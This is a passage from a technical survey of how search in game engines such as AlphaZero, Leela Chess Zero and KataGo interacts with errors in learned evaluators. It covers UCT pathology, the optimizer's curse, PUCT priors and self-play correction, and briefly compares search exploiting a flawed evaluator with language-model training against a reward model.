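UCT can fail in this way even with a perfect evaluator. If the bonus is large enough, the search spreads its visits evenly and averages over many positions that good players would never reach. Deep in the tree, the proportion of won positions is nearly the same below a winning move as below a losing one, so the two moves get nearly equal averages even though every individual score is correct. Nguyen and Ramanujan proved this for a critical rate of 1 and a bonus constant of at least √(N³ / (2 log N)), where N is the number of visits. For 1,000 visits that is about 8,500, far above any sensible setting, but in their experiments the problem also appeared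 at much lower values.

To see whether such games resemble chess, Nguyen and Ramanujan used deep Stockfish searches to judge the moves in sampled chess positions. The critical rate was above 0.9 in 40% to 50% of the positions. Their method probably makes chess look less forgiving than it is, because they ignored draws and counted any positive score as a win, so a move that turns a slight advantage into a slight disadvantage counts as losing the game. Their artificial evaluator also lacks the gradual changes in score that protect minimax in Luštrek's model. They leave open whether UCT is pathological in real games.

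In an extended version of the paper, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) also ran alpha-beta search on the artificial games and found that it was pathological too, especially at critical rates of 0.7 and above. In Pearl's game, however, UCT showed little or no pathology. A game can therefore make deep minimax search unreliable without doing the same to a search that averages, such as UCT.

### Traps in chess

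In chess, averaging can miss short forced losses. *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) found that "shallow traps", positions in which a plausible move allows the opponent to force a win within a few moves, are common in chess, even in grandmaster games, but unlikely in Go. Minimax detects these traps, while UCT, which averages results, tends to miss them and spends much of its time on far deeper lines.

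Suppose a move allows 30 replies, of which one wins for the opponent and the other 29 leave the engine with a score of 0.60. Minimax scores the move at 0. If UCT has visited each reply once, their average is 0.58. UCT will return to the winning reply more often and the average will fall, but this takes many visits. If the opponent needs three precise moves to win, UCT has to find each of them among many alternatives before the average clearly reflects the danger. Alpha-beta searches every relevant line to a certain depth, so it finds any trap within that depth.

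These findings fit the early record of the two methods. UCT brought rapid progress in Go, but *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012), by the same researchers, notes that attempts to repeat its success in chess had failed. AlphaZero's later victory over Stockfish showed that MCTS can succeed in chess despite the traps. Plain UCT begins by trying every reply, whereas AlphaZero's policy network can give the winning reply a high prior, so the search examines it early and often.

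## Random and systematic errors under selection

Backup determines how the evaluator's errors combine up the tree, but the harm they do also depends on how they are spread over the options. An evaluator that is slightly wrong about every position can have the same average error as one that is badly wrong about a few, yet a larger search affects them very differently.

Goodhart's law says that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. The alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant divides the law into four effects, two of which can arise from an engine's own search. The regressional effect occurs because a score is the true value plus noise, so choosing the highest score partly selects for noise that raises the score. The extremal effect occurs when the highest scores come from unusual cases, where the normal relation between score and value no longer holds. The other two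 effects involve mistaking correlation for cause, and opponents who manipulate the measure.

### Choosing among noisy scores

Suppose each of an engine's options gives it a 50% chance of winning. The evaluator scores each option with independent, normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the engine picks the option with the highest score. On average, the highest of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 1.54, the highest of 100 is about 2.51, and the highest of 1,000 is about 3.24. Multiplying by 0.05 shows that the engine overrates its choice by an average of about 0.08 with 10 options, 0.13 with 100 and 0.16 with 1,000. With 1,000 options, the chosen option's score therefore averages about 66%, although its true chance of winning is 50%. The choice is no worse than average, because all the options are equally good.

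*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that it occurs even if every estimate is right on average.

Smith and Winkler's example has three options and noise with a standard deviation of 1. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives the figures below, which replace the understated ones in the original paper. Disappointment is the amount by which the chosen option falls short of its estimate.

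| Gap in true value between neighbouring options | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The curse is strongest when the options are nearly equal, but that is also when a wrong choice does the least harm. When one option is far better than the rest, noise rarely changes the decision.

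Smith and Winkler recommend correcting the estimates with Bayesian methods. If true values vary around an average m with standard deviation τ, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the best estimate of an option with score s is

m + (s − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

With τ = 0.10 and σ = 0.05, the fraction is 0.8, so an option that scores 0.20 above average is probably about 0.16 above average. If all the scores are equally noisy, this correction never changes their order, so the option with the highest score remains the best choice. The order can change if some scores are noisier than others. With m = 0.50, an option that scores 0.70 with noise of 0.10 has a corrected value of 0.60, while one that scores 0.65 with noise of 0.05 has a corrected value of 0.62. The search formula of Oren and colleagues makes a similar adjustment by giving less weight to moves with few visits.

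### Rare but severe errors

Now suppose one option in 1,000 is a disaster, a certain loss that the evaluator scores above everything else. The engine picks a disaster whenever its options include one. With n options, the probability of this is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 1% for 10 options, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. Ordinary testing may miss the problem, since a random sample of 500 options has a 61% chance of containing no disasters.

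The table below compares the two kinds of error. The options' true chances of winning vary around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the noise is again 0.05.

| Options | Estimate for the chosen option, noise only | Actual result, noise only | Actual result, noise and disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.29 |

With noise alone, a larger search makes the engine more overconfident but also more successful. When disasters are added, results improve at first and then collapse. The argument that search will ruin an engine's play therefore depends on extremal errors.

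A single disastrous leaf would rarely decide a move in chess or Go, because the engine also looks at the positions that follow it. The example better fits a whole branch of positions that the evaluator misjudges in the same way, as KataGo misjudges rings of stones.

### Leela Chess Zero against perfect play

Researchers can measure an evaluator's errors directly when they know the correct result of every move. In chess, databases called endgame tablebases give this result for every position with up to seven pieces. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, 2021) used them to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero.

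Haque tested 20.6 million positions from six four-piece endgames, choosing only positions where the legal moves lead to different results. A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. The strong network was the best of its training run, and the weak one was from early in training. The table totals the mistakes across all six endgames.

| Network | Policy alone | 400 simulations | 800 simulations | 1,600 simulations |
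|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2,061,880 | 171,936 | 115,659 | 79,991 |
| Strong | 47,581 | 714 | 249 | 89 |

With 1,600 simulations, the number of mistakes fell by 96% for the weak network and by 99.8% for the strong one. Haque also sampled 830,716 positions from a harder endgame, with king, queen and rook against king and queen. The strong network's error rate in that endgame fell from 1.86% without search to 0.03% with 1,600 simulations. If overrated positions regularly drew the search towards bad moves, the number of mistakes should have risen with more simulations.

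Some of the network's errors, however, were systematic. Haque grouped the positions by their distance from checkmate and found that the policy alone did worst at distances that few positions share, even when the checkmate was close. Perhaps the network had seen too few such positions in training, though Haque did not count them. The pattern disappeared with 400 simulations. In the queen-against-rook endgame, the remaining mistakes all occurred far from checkmate, where a small search is unlikely to reach the end of the game.

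These endgames favour search because, with so few pieces, it can often reach a checkmate or a new queen. The error rate rose steeply from four pieces to five, so the results are weak evidence of how often the engine errs with 20 or 30 pieces.

### Positions where search makes the choice worse

In a few positions, the policy chose the right move and the search replaced it with a wrong one. In one of Haque's examples, each side has a king and a pawn. White wins by advancing the pawn, while a certain king move only draws. The policy gives the pawn move a slightly higher prior, 0.356 against 0.348. But the value network scores the position after the pawn move at 0.11 and the one after the king move at 0.15, and searches of 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations all choose the king move.

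The network scores the positions along the winning line as roughly equal until both pawns have become queens and White has given several checks, when the score jumps above 0.99. The search first reaches these high-scoring positions after about 2,200 simulations and switches to the winning move at about 2,700.

In this example, the drawn position scores 0.15 too high and the won position about 0.9 too low, so the search errs more by underrating a good move than by overrating a bad one. Another position, with a pawn against a rook, fits the exploitation argument better. The network scores a drawn position at 0.91 and a won one at 0.85, and the search needs about 12,000 simulations to find a winning move. Even here, search did not cause the mistake, because the policy alone also ranked the drawing move higher.

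The longest delay occurred in the five-piece endgame. The search preferred a winning move for its first 36 simulations, then drawing moves until simulation 80,187. Haque calls this a local case of pathology.

Such delays occur because the policy's influence fades as visits accumulate, and the choice of move then depends on the average score. If the network's evaluations of most positions below a move are wrong in the same direction, further visits add more scores with the same error. The average changes only when the search gets past those positions to ones the network evaluates accurately.

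### Half-point endgames in Go

In Go, an engine may have to search much further before it reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, tested KataGo on 22 endgame puzzles from a book on the mathematics of Go. White moves first and wins each puzzle by half a point with perfect play, but most have only one or two winning moves. The researchers checked KataGo's choices with an exact solver, which divides the board into independent regions and calculates the value of each.

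KataGo's strong network found a winning move in 58% of the puzzles without search and in 74% with 100 visits. Husna and Müller then doubled the number of visits ten times, to 102,400. With a much weaker network, KataGo's success rate rose steadily to about 60%. With the strong network, it rose and then declined. Each puzzle accounts for 4.5 percentage points, so the decline may come from only a few puzzles. Husna and Müller suspect that KataGo's correct answers to several puzzles were partly luck.

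In a modified version of one puzzle, KataGo switched to a winning move after 1,600 visits but returned to a losing one in deeper searches. It gave high estimates to losing moves as well as winning ones, so small differences between the estimates decided its choice. In another puzzle, KataGo never evaluated the only winning move as a win. After 25,600 visits, it spent nearly all its further visits on a losing move.

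Husna and Müller found that KataGo had particular trouble with long corridors of similar value and often preferred a simple capture worth slightly less. This error is systematic rather than random.

The puzzles are unusually difficult, and in most games an error of half a point wouldn't change the winner. Husna and Müller also had KataGo, using 500 visits per move, play against the solver from later and generally easier stages of some of the puzzles. KataGo kept its win in 90.8% of these games.

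### Connect Four and Chomp

Systematic errors can also survive training in much simpler games. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero-style agents to play Connect Four and compared their moves with a perfect solver's. Over 60 games of self-play, the agents chose a move that the solver rated best 78.5% of the time, and they usually departed from perfect play within the first two moves. Some of these departures may have been harmless, because the solver ranks faster wins above slower ones.

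The researchers also tested Chomp, in which players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular board and removing it along with everything below and to its right. The player who has to take the top-left corner loses. When a winning move existed, the agents found one 61% of the time on a 9×10 board and 47% of the time on a 10×11 board. They got the first move wrong in every game on these two boards. But on square boards, they found a winning move every time in the games the researchers examined. The first player can win on a square board by leaving one row and one column of equal length, then copying the opponent's moves. Mathematicians know of no comparably simple rule for most rectangular boards.

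Kong and colleagues then added the solver's answers to the training, without changing the search. The new agents made no mistakes in 60 games on the 10×11 board. The original agents' errors therefore came at least partly from their self-play training, rather than from a network too small to learn the right moves.

### Searching outside the training data

The drafting search that Segan and colleagues studied could never reach an exact result, because the draft ends before the match begins. Every score therefore came from the learned evaluator, which gave the search a better opportunity to exploit the evaluator's errors than search has in chess or Go.

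The 1.94 million drafts in the researchers' data cover a small fraction of the roughly 700 trillion possible match-ups, and the search often chose teams that these drafts barely covered. Segan and colleagues called a team rare if it included a trio of characters, or heroes, that people had played together fewer than 25 times in the training data. Of the search's teams, 63% were rare, compared with 5% of human teams. Most of the search's rare teams were close to the limit of 25, though, and only one team in 17,200 contained a trio that nobody had played. The search also often reused the same combinations. One trio, which people had played together 13 times, accounted for 34% of its rare teams.

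The researchers then used 260,539 later games to test whether the evaluator was more wrong about rare teams than about common ones. They first predicted each result from the strength of the individual heroes, the map and the players' skill level. They then took the extra value that the evaluator assigned to a team's particular combination of heroes and measured how much of it appeared in the results. The share was 92% for rare teams and 87% for common ones, a difference within the margin of error. Six other definitions of rarity gave similar results, and so did evaluators trained on data that ended four months or a year before the test.

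The main error found was an example of the optimizer's curse. Among human teams, the 10% with the largest estimated extra value won about 1.4 percentage points less often than predicted, whether the teams were rare or common. The search's own teams had much less estimated extra value, about 2 points compared with 10 for this group, and the fitted model implies that the evaluator did not overrate them.

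### The cost of barring rare teams

A common precaution against exploitation is to keep the search close to its training data. Segan and colleagues tried this by forbidding picks that create a rare trio, unless no other pick was possible. In most of the simulated worlds, the ban lowered the drafting program's win probability by between 2.2 and 2.7 points, more than the 1.6 points lost to the evaluator's errors. Even a search that used every team's true strength lost 3.0 points under the ban, because many rare teams are good.

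The ban would make up for the points it loses only if all rare teams were about 4.5 points worse than the evaluator estimated. Judging by the real games, the difference is at most about 2 points. Training the program under the same ban reduced the loss from 2.6 points to 1.1, because the program learned to choose better among the permitted teams. Lowering a team's score when several evaluators score it differently, another common precaution, had almost no effect on how often the search chose rare teams.

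The 2-point limit comes from teams that people chose, and search may choose rare teams that are harder to predict. Segan and colleagues found signs of this in their simulated worlds. Their model's 90% intervals contained the true strength of teams chosen by people 89% to 90% of the time, but the true strength of teams chosen by search only 63% to 89% of the time. The simulated worlds also depend on the form of the model behind them. With their default settings, they failed to reproduce the poor results of real teams that included a trio seen only one to four times. The most direct test would be for people to play real matches with the teams the search recommends, which the researchers have begun to arrange.

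### When search exploits the evaluator

The evaluator with leaked statistics has a harmful systematic error. The leaked result barely changes the win rate of a combination that has appeared in thousands of games, but when a combination has appeared in only a few, its win rate strongly indicates the result. The evaluator therefore learned to give the statistics too much weight.

Segan and colleagues split their data in half, using one half for the evaluator and the search and the other for independent judges. They first increased only the search used to choose a draft, from 1,024 to 16,384 simulations. The leaked evaluator's estimate of the search's chance of winning rose from 75% to 83%, while the judges' estimate rose from 64% to 67%. The extra search increased overconfidence but still improved the drafts. With a leak-free evaluator, the judges' estimate rose from 66% to 72%.

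More search made the drafting program clearly worse when the researchers used it in training. As they raised the number of simulations from 200 to 800, the judges' estimate fell from 69% to 61%, and the share of badly built teams, such as those without a healer, rose from 27% to 75%. Programs trained with the leak-free evaluator improved slightly under the same judges. A likely reason for the difference is that training repeats the selection over hundreds of thousands of drafts, so the program learns to prefer combinations that the evaluator overrates. A similar pattern occurs when developers train language models against a learned reward model.

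Segan and colleagues trained four networks from different random starting points on the same leaked statistics. Comparing the networks did not expose the leak, because they all shared the same error and so agreed closely about the drafts that the search chose.

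## How the policy network steers search towards familiar moves

An error in the evaluator can affect the choice of move only if the search reaches the position where the error occurs. In AlphaZero-style engines, the policy network largely determines which positions the search reaches. It learns to predict the moves that search chose in earlier self-play games, so a high prior usually means that the engine has often played similar moves. The value network has therefore been trained on more positions like the ones that follow. Perhaps search avoids the evaluator's worst errors simply because it rarely reaches unfamiliar positions.

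### The PUCT rule

At each position in the tree, the search picks the move with the highest total of

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Here s is the position and a is a move. Q(s,a) is the average score of visits through the move, and P(s,a) is its prior. N(s) is the number of visits to all moves from the position, N(s,a) is the number to this move, and the constant c sets how much the prior matters. The second term is the bonus, which falls each time the search tries the move and rises slowly as the search tries other moves from the same position.

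Suppose values run from −1 to +1, c is 1.25, and the favoured move has a prior of 0.9 and a steady average value of 0.2. Unvisited moves start with a value of 0. After 100 visits, the favoured move's total is 0.2 + 1.25 × 0.9 × 10/101, or about 0.31. An unvisited move with a prior of 0.01 has a total of 1.25 × 0.01 × 10, or about 0.13. The search first tries the unvisited move after about 400 visits, when both totals reach about 0.255. If that move's prior were 0.001, the search would first try it after about 27,000 visits.

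If the new move scores 0.1, the search goes back to the favourite. If the new move keeps scoring 0.6, it gets all the following visits. But AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits, so the new move needs about 400 more to overtake the favourite. With a budget of 800 visits, an engine would find the better move but still play the favourite.

The same delay applies to a bad move that the value network overrates. In this example, a losing move with a prior of 0.001 cannot mislead a search of 1,000 visits, however highly the value network would score the resulting position. The rule cannot distinguish such a move from a brilliant one that the policy network has also given a low prior.

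In practice, c often grows with the search. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, give the formula for MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, which also learns the rules of its game:

c = 1.25 + log((N(s) + 19,653) / 19,652).

With this formula, the move with a prior of 0.001 gets its first visit after about 14,000 visits instead of 27,000.

### A compromise between value and prior

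DeepMind's researchers designed the PUCT rule by hand, but it turns out to approximate the solution of a well-defined problem. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, consider how to divide the visits at a position among its legal moves. If y(a) is the share for move a and q(a) is its value, the best division maximizes

Σ q(a) · y(a) − λ · KL(P, y).

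The first part is the average value of the moves, weighted by their shares. The second part is a penalty for departing from the prior, where

KL(P, y) = Σ P(a) · log(P(a) / y(a)).

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the shares equal the priors and grows as they move apart. The weight of the penalty is

λ = c · √N / (k + N),

where N is the number of visits and k is the number of legal moves. The solution gives each move a share of λ · P(a) / (α − q(a)), with α chosen so that the shares add up to 1.

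Grill and colleagues proved that PUCT always selects the move for which an additional visit would increase this objective fastest. The actual shares therefore follow the ideal ones. If the ideal shares stay fixed, the gap for any move is at most (k − 1)/(k + N), which is about 3 percentage points for 30 moves and 1,000 visits. (The researchers count one extra visit for every move, to avoid dividing by zero.)

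Once the visits far outnumber the legal moves, λ is close to c/√N, so quadrupling the search halves the penalty. The table shows how this affects a choice between two moves, again with c at 1.25. Move A has a prior of 0.9 and a value of 0.2, while move B has a prior of 0.1 and a value of 0.3.

| Visits | Penalty weight λ | Ideal share of visits for B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 14% |
| 100 | 0.12 | 26% |
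| 1,000 | 0.04 | 66% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 89% |

Move B overtakes move A after about 400 visits. The engine mostly plays the moves its policy network rates highest unless the search budget is large enough for the values to decide the choice.

### Stronger play under a weaker restraint

The prior can't be the whole explanation for why search resists evaluation errors, because its influence weakens as engines search more, yet they mostly become less vulnerable to those errors. In Haque's chess endgames, going from 400 to 1,600 simulations roughly halves the weight of the penalty for departing from the prior, but the strong network made far fewer mistakes. The half-point Go puzzles are a possible exception, since KataGo's strong network did best on them at moderate search budgets.

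The penalty's weight depends on how often the search has visited each position, however, and it visits most positions in a large tree only a few times. A search with a million visits at the root may examine a position ten moves deep only 20 times, and there the prior still almost entirely decides which moves it tries. More search weakens the penalty near the root, where the averages rest on many scores, but leaves it strong near the leaves, where a single bad score could do more damage. This is sensible, but it also means the search can miss an opponent's surprising reply deep in the tree and overrate the line that allows it.

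Giving the value estimates more weight than the policy prior also helps only if those estimates are accurate. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) states that search improves on the policy as long as its value estimates are accurate enough under that policy. Staying close to the prior doesn't guarantee this accuracy, and the estimates don't always get worse when search moves away from it. Segan and colleagues, for instance, found their drafting evaluator about as accurate on rare teams as on common ones.

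A more direct test is to remove the learned prior. He and colleagues did this in three one-player tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and the Atari game Breakout. They ran MCTS with the exact rules, once with the prior of a trained MuZero agent and once with a uniform prior, which treats all moves alike. The learned prior gave better results with few simulations, but the gap closed quickly as the number grew. The gap did not close quickly when the search used MuZero's learned version of the rules instead.

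With exact rules, the prior mainly saved time. But the test has an important limit. To isolate the effect of the rules, the researchers replaced the value network with random playouts at the leaves, so an unguided search had no learned evaluator to exploit. The tasks also have few moves, whereas a uniform prior in Go would spread the first few hundred visits over the whole board.

### First-play urgency

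Engine designers can adjust how strongly the prior restrains the search, for example by changing the value that unvisited moves start with, known as first-play urgency. If this value is fixed at 0, the restraint depends on who is winning. When the favoured move is worth 0.8, a move with a prior of 0.01 gets its first visit after about 4,300 visits instead of 400. When the favoured move is worth −0.5, every unvisited move has a higher value, so after three visits the search starts trying all the others, including absurd ones.

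Engines such as KataGo and Leela Chess Zero avoid this by basing an unvisited move's starting value on the position's average value, usually setting it a little lower. In the example, if unvisited moves start 0.2 below the favourite, the move with a prior of 0.01 gets its first visit after about 400 visits, whoever is winning. If they start level with the favourite, it gets its first visit after about 90 visits, so a small change in this setting can matter as much as a large change in the search budget.

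### Gumbel AlphaZero

Gumbel AlphaZero separates two decisions that PUCT combines: which moves to examine and how much to trust the results. At the root, it randomly draws a limited number of candidate moves, favouring those to which the policy network gives higher probability. It then divides its visits among them by sequential halving. With 16 candidates and 64 visits, for example, it gives each candidate one visit, drops the worse half, gives the remaining eight two visits each, and continues until the last two have received eight more visits each. A promising move doesn't have to catch up with one that the search favoured early and has already visited hundreds of times. According to He and colleagues, this approach let MuZero play Go well with as few as two or four simulations per move.

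In Gumbel AlphaZero's formula, prior × exp(A/η), the search results have a weight of 1/η. Oren and colleagues give the rule for this weight:

1/η = c_scale × (c_visit + the visits to the most-visited move).

In Gumbel AlphaZero, with c_visit set to 50 and c_scale to 1, a move with a prior of 0.01 can overcome a rival with a prior of 0.9 if its value is 0.075 higher when the most-visited move has 10 visits. At 1,000 visits, its value needs to be only 0.004 higher. The prior's influence fades faster than under PUCT because the weight on values grows linearly with visits rather than with their square root.

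Following the prior less closely did not make search weaker. In a comparison of six searches over the same network, PUCT came last in almost every case. The network came from Gumbel AlphaZero's own training, which may have favoured the Gumbel versions, and the searches differ in more than how closely they follow the prior. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that engines need a strong prior to protect them from their evaluator's errors.

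Oren and colleagues also point out a problem with measuring reliability by visits. A move may have many visits partly because its first few scores were too high by chance, and this bias shrinks more slowly than ordinary noise. They therefore weighted the search's results by the square root of the visits, instead of the visits, when they trained their network to predict the value of each move.

### How KataGo adjusts its search

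KataGo tries to estimate where its evaluator is unreliable. According to KataGo's documentation, an extra network output predicts how far the current estimate will differ from the search's estimates over roughly the next six turns. The predicted difference is low in calm positions and rises when a fight breaks out. A visit that ends in an uncertain position counts as only a fraction of a visit, both in the average and in the PUCT bonus. For example, if a visit that ends in an unresolved fight scores 0.8 with a weight of 0.25, and another visit scores 0.2 with full weight, the average is 0.32 instead of 0.5.

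Using predicted uncertainty works against errors that a little more search would expose. If the search makes the same mistake as the network, as it does with the rings of stones that KataGo's adversary captures, their evaluations match and the predicted uncertainty can stay low.

KataGo also adjusts c at each position in proportion to how much the scores vary there, because if all the differences between moves were twice as large, c would have to double for the search to behave the same way. The more stable the scores are, the more the search concentrates on the best moves. The first release to combine this with uncertainty weighting was about 75 Elo stronger than its predecessor, or about 50 after allowing for a better constant c in the older version.

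A third method corrects systematic errors during the search. When KataGo's network rates a sequence of moves as promising but deeper search refutes it, the same error is likely to recur wherever the sequence appears in the tree. KataGo groups positions by the last two moves and the pattern of stones around the latest one, and records the average gap between the network's estimate and the deeper result. It then subtracts 35% of that gap from the estimates for the whole group. If the network overrated the first position by 0.4, the next similar position would score 0.14 lower. This correction added 30 to 60 Elo.

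The most direct change to the prior was to use what the documentation calls an optimistic policy, which learns mainly from positions where the player to move soon did much better than the network had predicted. This steers the search towards moves that might turn out surprisingly well, and it added 40 to 90 Elo. If search were easily misled by moves that only look promising, this prior should make the engine weaker. The documentation says the exact reason for the gain is unknown, but suggests that the optimistic policy leads the search to check more possible tactics, keeping those that work and rejecting the rest.

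These ratings compare closely related versions of one engine, so the gains against other opponents may be smaller.

### Good moves with tiny priors

A selective search can overlook the best move. KataGo's documentation shows three positions in which an older network gave the correct move a prior of 0.11%, 0.03% or 0.008%. The table applies the earlier example to these priors, with the favoured move's value again at 0.2 and unvisited moves starting at 0. KataGo's search differs from the example in several ways, so the figures show only the rough scale of the problem.

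| Prior of the correct move | First visit with c fixed at 1.25 | First visit with MuZero's growing c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11% | 23,000 | 12,500 |
| 0.03% | 290,000 | 66,000 |
| 0.008% | 4 million | 370,000 |

Even these priors were higher than those of almost all the other moves on the board. KataGo makes use of this in training. During self-play, it adds random noise to the priors at the root and directs much of it to moves whose priors are low but still higher than most.

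In chess, the moves that the policy network overlooks follow a pattern. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied a 15-layer Leela Chess Zero network and recorded the move it would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many tactical puzzles, an intermediate layer chose the right move but the final layer chose a different one. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 puzzles, selected by similar criteria, that the network solved.

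In 87% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move began a line with a sacrifice, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead. Nearly half ended in checkmate. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's internal activity to reduce its preference for safe play, it solved 72% of the forgotten puzzles. The policy network had apparently learned that safe moves are usually better, and it chose them even in positions where they were worse.

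In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value output rated the position after the correct move above the one after the chosen move. Examining both moves would therefore have given the search a reason to switch to the correct one almost at once. Here the value output corrects the policy, but the search may examine the correct move too late. Because the puzzles are a selected set, they don't show how often an engine loses a game this way.

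### Igo Hatsuyoron 120

The most thoroughly studied case in Go is problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713. Many players consider it the hardest Go problem ever composed. It has large groups fighting to capture each other, a rare formation called a hanezeki, and early choices whose effects can take up to 100 moves to appear. *Updates and a New Run*, a post from Jane Street, the trading firm where KataGo's author worked, reports that every earlier engine known to the post's author, including KataGo, missed many of the key moves.

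*Igo Hatsuyōron 120 (2019)*, a website about the problem, lists three obstacles for engines. Neural networks handle large capturing races badly, such a position probably never appeared in their training, and their basic judgement can't change during a game. The last obstacle is why search alone helps so little. Search can show that one line fails, but the priors and values in the next unfamiliar line come from the same unchanged network.

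KataGo's author therefore trained a special network for a week on 28 graphics processors, starting from KataGo's then-strongest network. About 70% of the self-play games began from the problem, mostly from positions in lines that people had studied. The program received these positions but no information about which moves people thought best. It found the guzumi, one of the strangest known moves, only in the last few days of training.

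The trained network handled most of the problem well and produced three new moves. The best line people had found gave Black a win by 3 points, while KataGo now estimated a White win by 1 or 2. In some lines its estimates were still far off, and in others it needed at least tens of thousands of visits to settle on what seemed to be the right move.

In the forum thread *KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120*, Friday9i describes a second project that continued the work for 11 months. Thomas Redecker, an expert on the problem, looked for positions that the network handled incorrectly. The network then played against itself from those positions until it handled them correctly, and Redecker looked for new ones. The result was again a win for White by one or two points, depending on what one assumes about how the starting position arose.

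Training changed both the policy and the value output, so we can't tell from this case how much of the original failure came from low priors and how much from misjudged fights. But each fault makes the other harder to correct. If the search rarely tries a move, it gathers little information about what the move leads to, and if the value network misjudges the result, the search may not return to the move even after visiting it. In the second project, a person who knew the problem well had to guide the network to the positions it had misjudged.

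## How self-play training corrects the errors that search finds

Self-play training can correct the value network's errors, whereas the policy network can only keep the engine away from the positions where they occur. When the search steers into a position because the value network's estimate is too high, the engine tends to lose that game, and the loss becomes training data.

### The training loop

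AlphaZero starts with random weights and improves by playing against itself. It runs MCTS for both sides, with 800 visits per move. In training, unlike in matches, it then picks each move at random, in proportion to the visits, so that the games differ. When a game ends, the rules determine the result z, on the same scale from −1 to +1 as the network's value. For every position, the program stores z, from the point of view of the player to move, and the share of visits π(a) that each move a received.

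The program then draws random samples of stored positions and adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

Here v is the network's value for the position and p(a) is its prior for each move. The first term trains v to predict the result of the game. The second is smallest when the priors equal the shares of visits, so it trains the policy to predict how the search will distribute its visits. The third, scaled by a small constant c, penalizes large network weights. The updated network then guides the next games. Silver and colleagues repeated this cycle for 44 million games in chess and 21 million in Go.

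### What happens to an overrated position

Suppose White can enter a position that the value network scores at +0.6 for White, although Black has a winning reply. White plays the move because the high score leads its search to favour it. If Black's search finds the reply, White usually loses, and the position enters the training data with a result of −1. The squared error is then (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56. A score of −0.8 would have given an error of 0.04, so training lowers the score.

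The score with the smallest squared error over many games is the average result. If White loses nine games out of ten from this position, the score settles near −0.8. White's searches then give the move fewer visits, and the policy learns to give it a lower prior. The scores of similar positions usually fall too, because the network uses the same weights for all of them.

Sometimes White's own search finds the danger first. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) gives the example of a network that rates a move highly because it wins a pawn, until the search finds a dangerous reply. The search then shifts its visits to a safer move, and the policy learns from that shift without White having to lose a game.

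Errors that underrate a position can be harder to correct. If the network underrates a position for White, it overrates the same position for Black, so Black's search will steer towards it when it can, and White's wins will raise the score. But if only White can bring the position about, for example by a sacrifice, White avoids it and self-play produces no games that would correct the score. This may have happened in Haque's king-and-pawn endgame, where the network's largest error was scoring a won position about 0.9 too low.

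### Conditions for the correction

Self-play training resembles adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that a network gets wrong, label them with the right answers and train the network on them. In self-play, the search finds the errors as it looks for winning moves, and the rules of the game supply the right answers, so nobody has to know in advance which positions the network misjudges.

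This works only if the training games reach the position and the opponent punishes the mistake. If Black finds the winning reply in only three games out of ten, White's average result is +0.4, and the network learns to score a lost position as promising. The recorded winner of each game is still correct, but the result depends on how well both sides played after the position arose.

Self-play also corrects errors only while training continues. A frozen network repeats its errors no matter how many games it loses because of them, as KataGo did against its adversary. A frozen reward model likewise repeats its errors while another model trains against it.

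### How training games reach more positions

To try moves that the policy would neglect, AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors at the root of each search during training. KataGo does the same, and Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the formula:

P(a) = 0.75 · p(a) + 0.25 · η(a).

The noise values η(a) add up to 1 over all legal moves, and a few moves usually receive most of the total. In the earlier example, PUCT first tried a move with a prior of 0.001 after about 27,000 visits. If that move draws a noise value of 0.2, its prior rises to about 0.05 and PUCT first tries it after about 30 visits.

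Wu noticed that a good move can look bad after its first visit, in which case the search drops it without finding its merit. KataGo therefore guarantees a minimum number of visits to every root move that has received at least one. The minimum is √(2 · P(a) · N), where P(a) is the move's prior and N is the total number of visits so far. For a prior of 0.05 in a search of 600 visits, this is about 8 visits. Most of these moves are bad, so before training the policy, KataGo subtracts the visits that PUCT would not have made by itself. The policy then learns about a forced move only if the move turned out well.

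KataGo also trains more often on positions where the search disagreed strongly with the prior. Braun's chess program uses the same idea, choosing 70% of its training positions by the size of this disagreement and the other 30% at random. The random 30% is a safeguard, because a large disagreement can also come from search noise or outdated data.

With limited computing power, self-play must trade larger searches, which help train the policy, against more games, which help train the value. The policy learns from every move, but only if the search is large enough to produce move probabilities that differ from the policy's own. The value gets one noisy result per game, so it benefits from many quick games. KataGo ran a full search of 600 visits, later 1,000, on a quarter of turns and a fast search of 100, later 200, on the rest. It trained only on positions from the full searches. Wu found that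 this worked better than a range of fixed visit counts.

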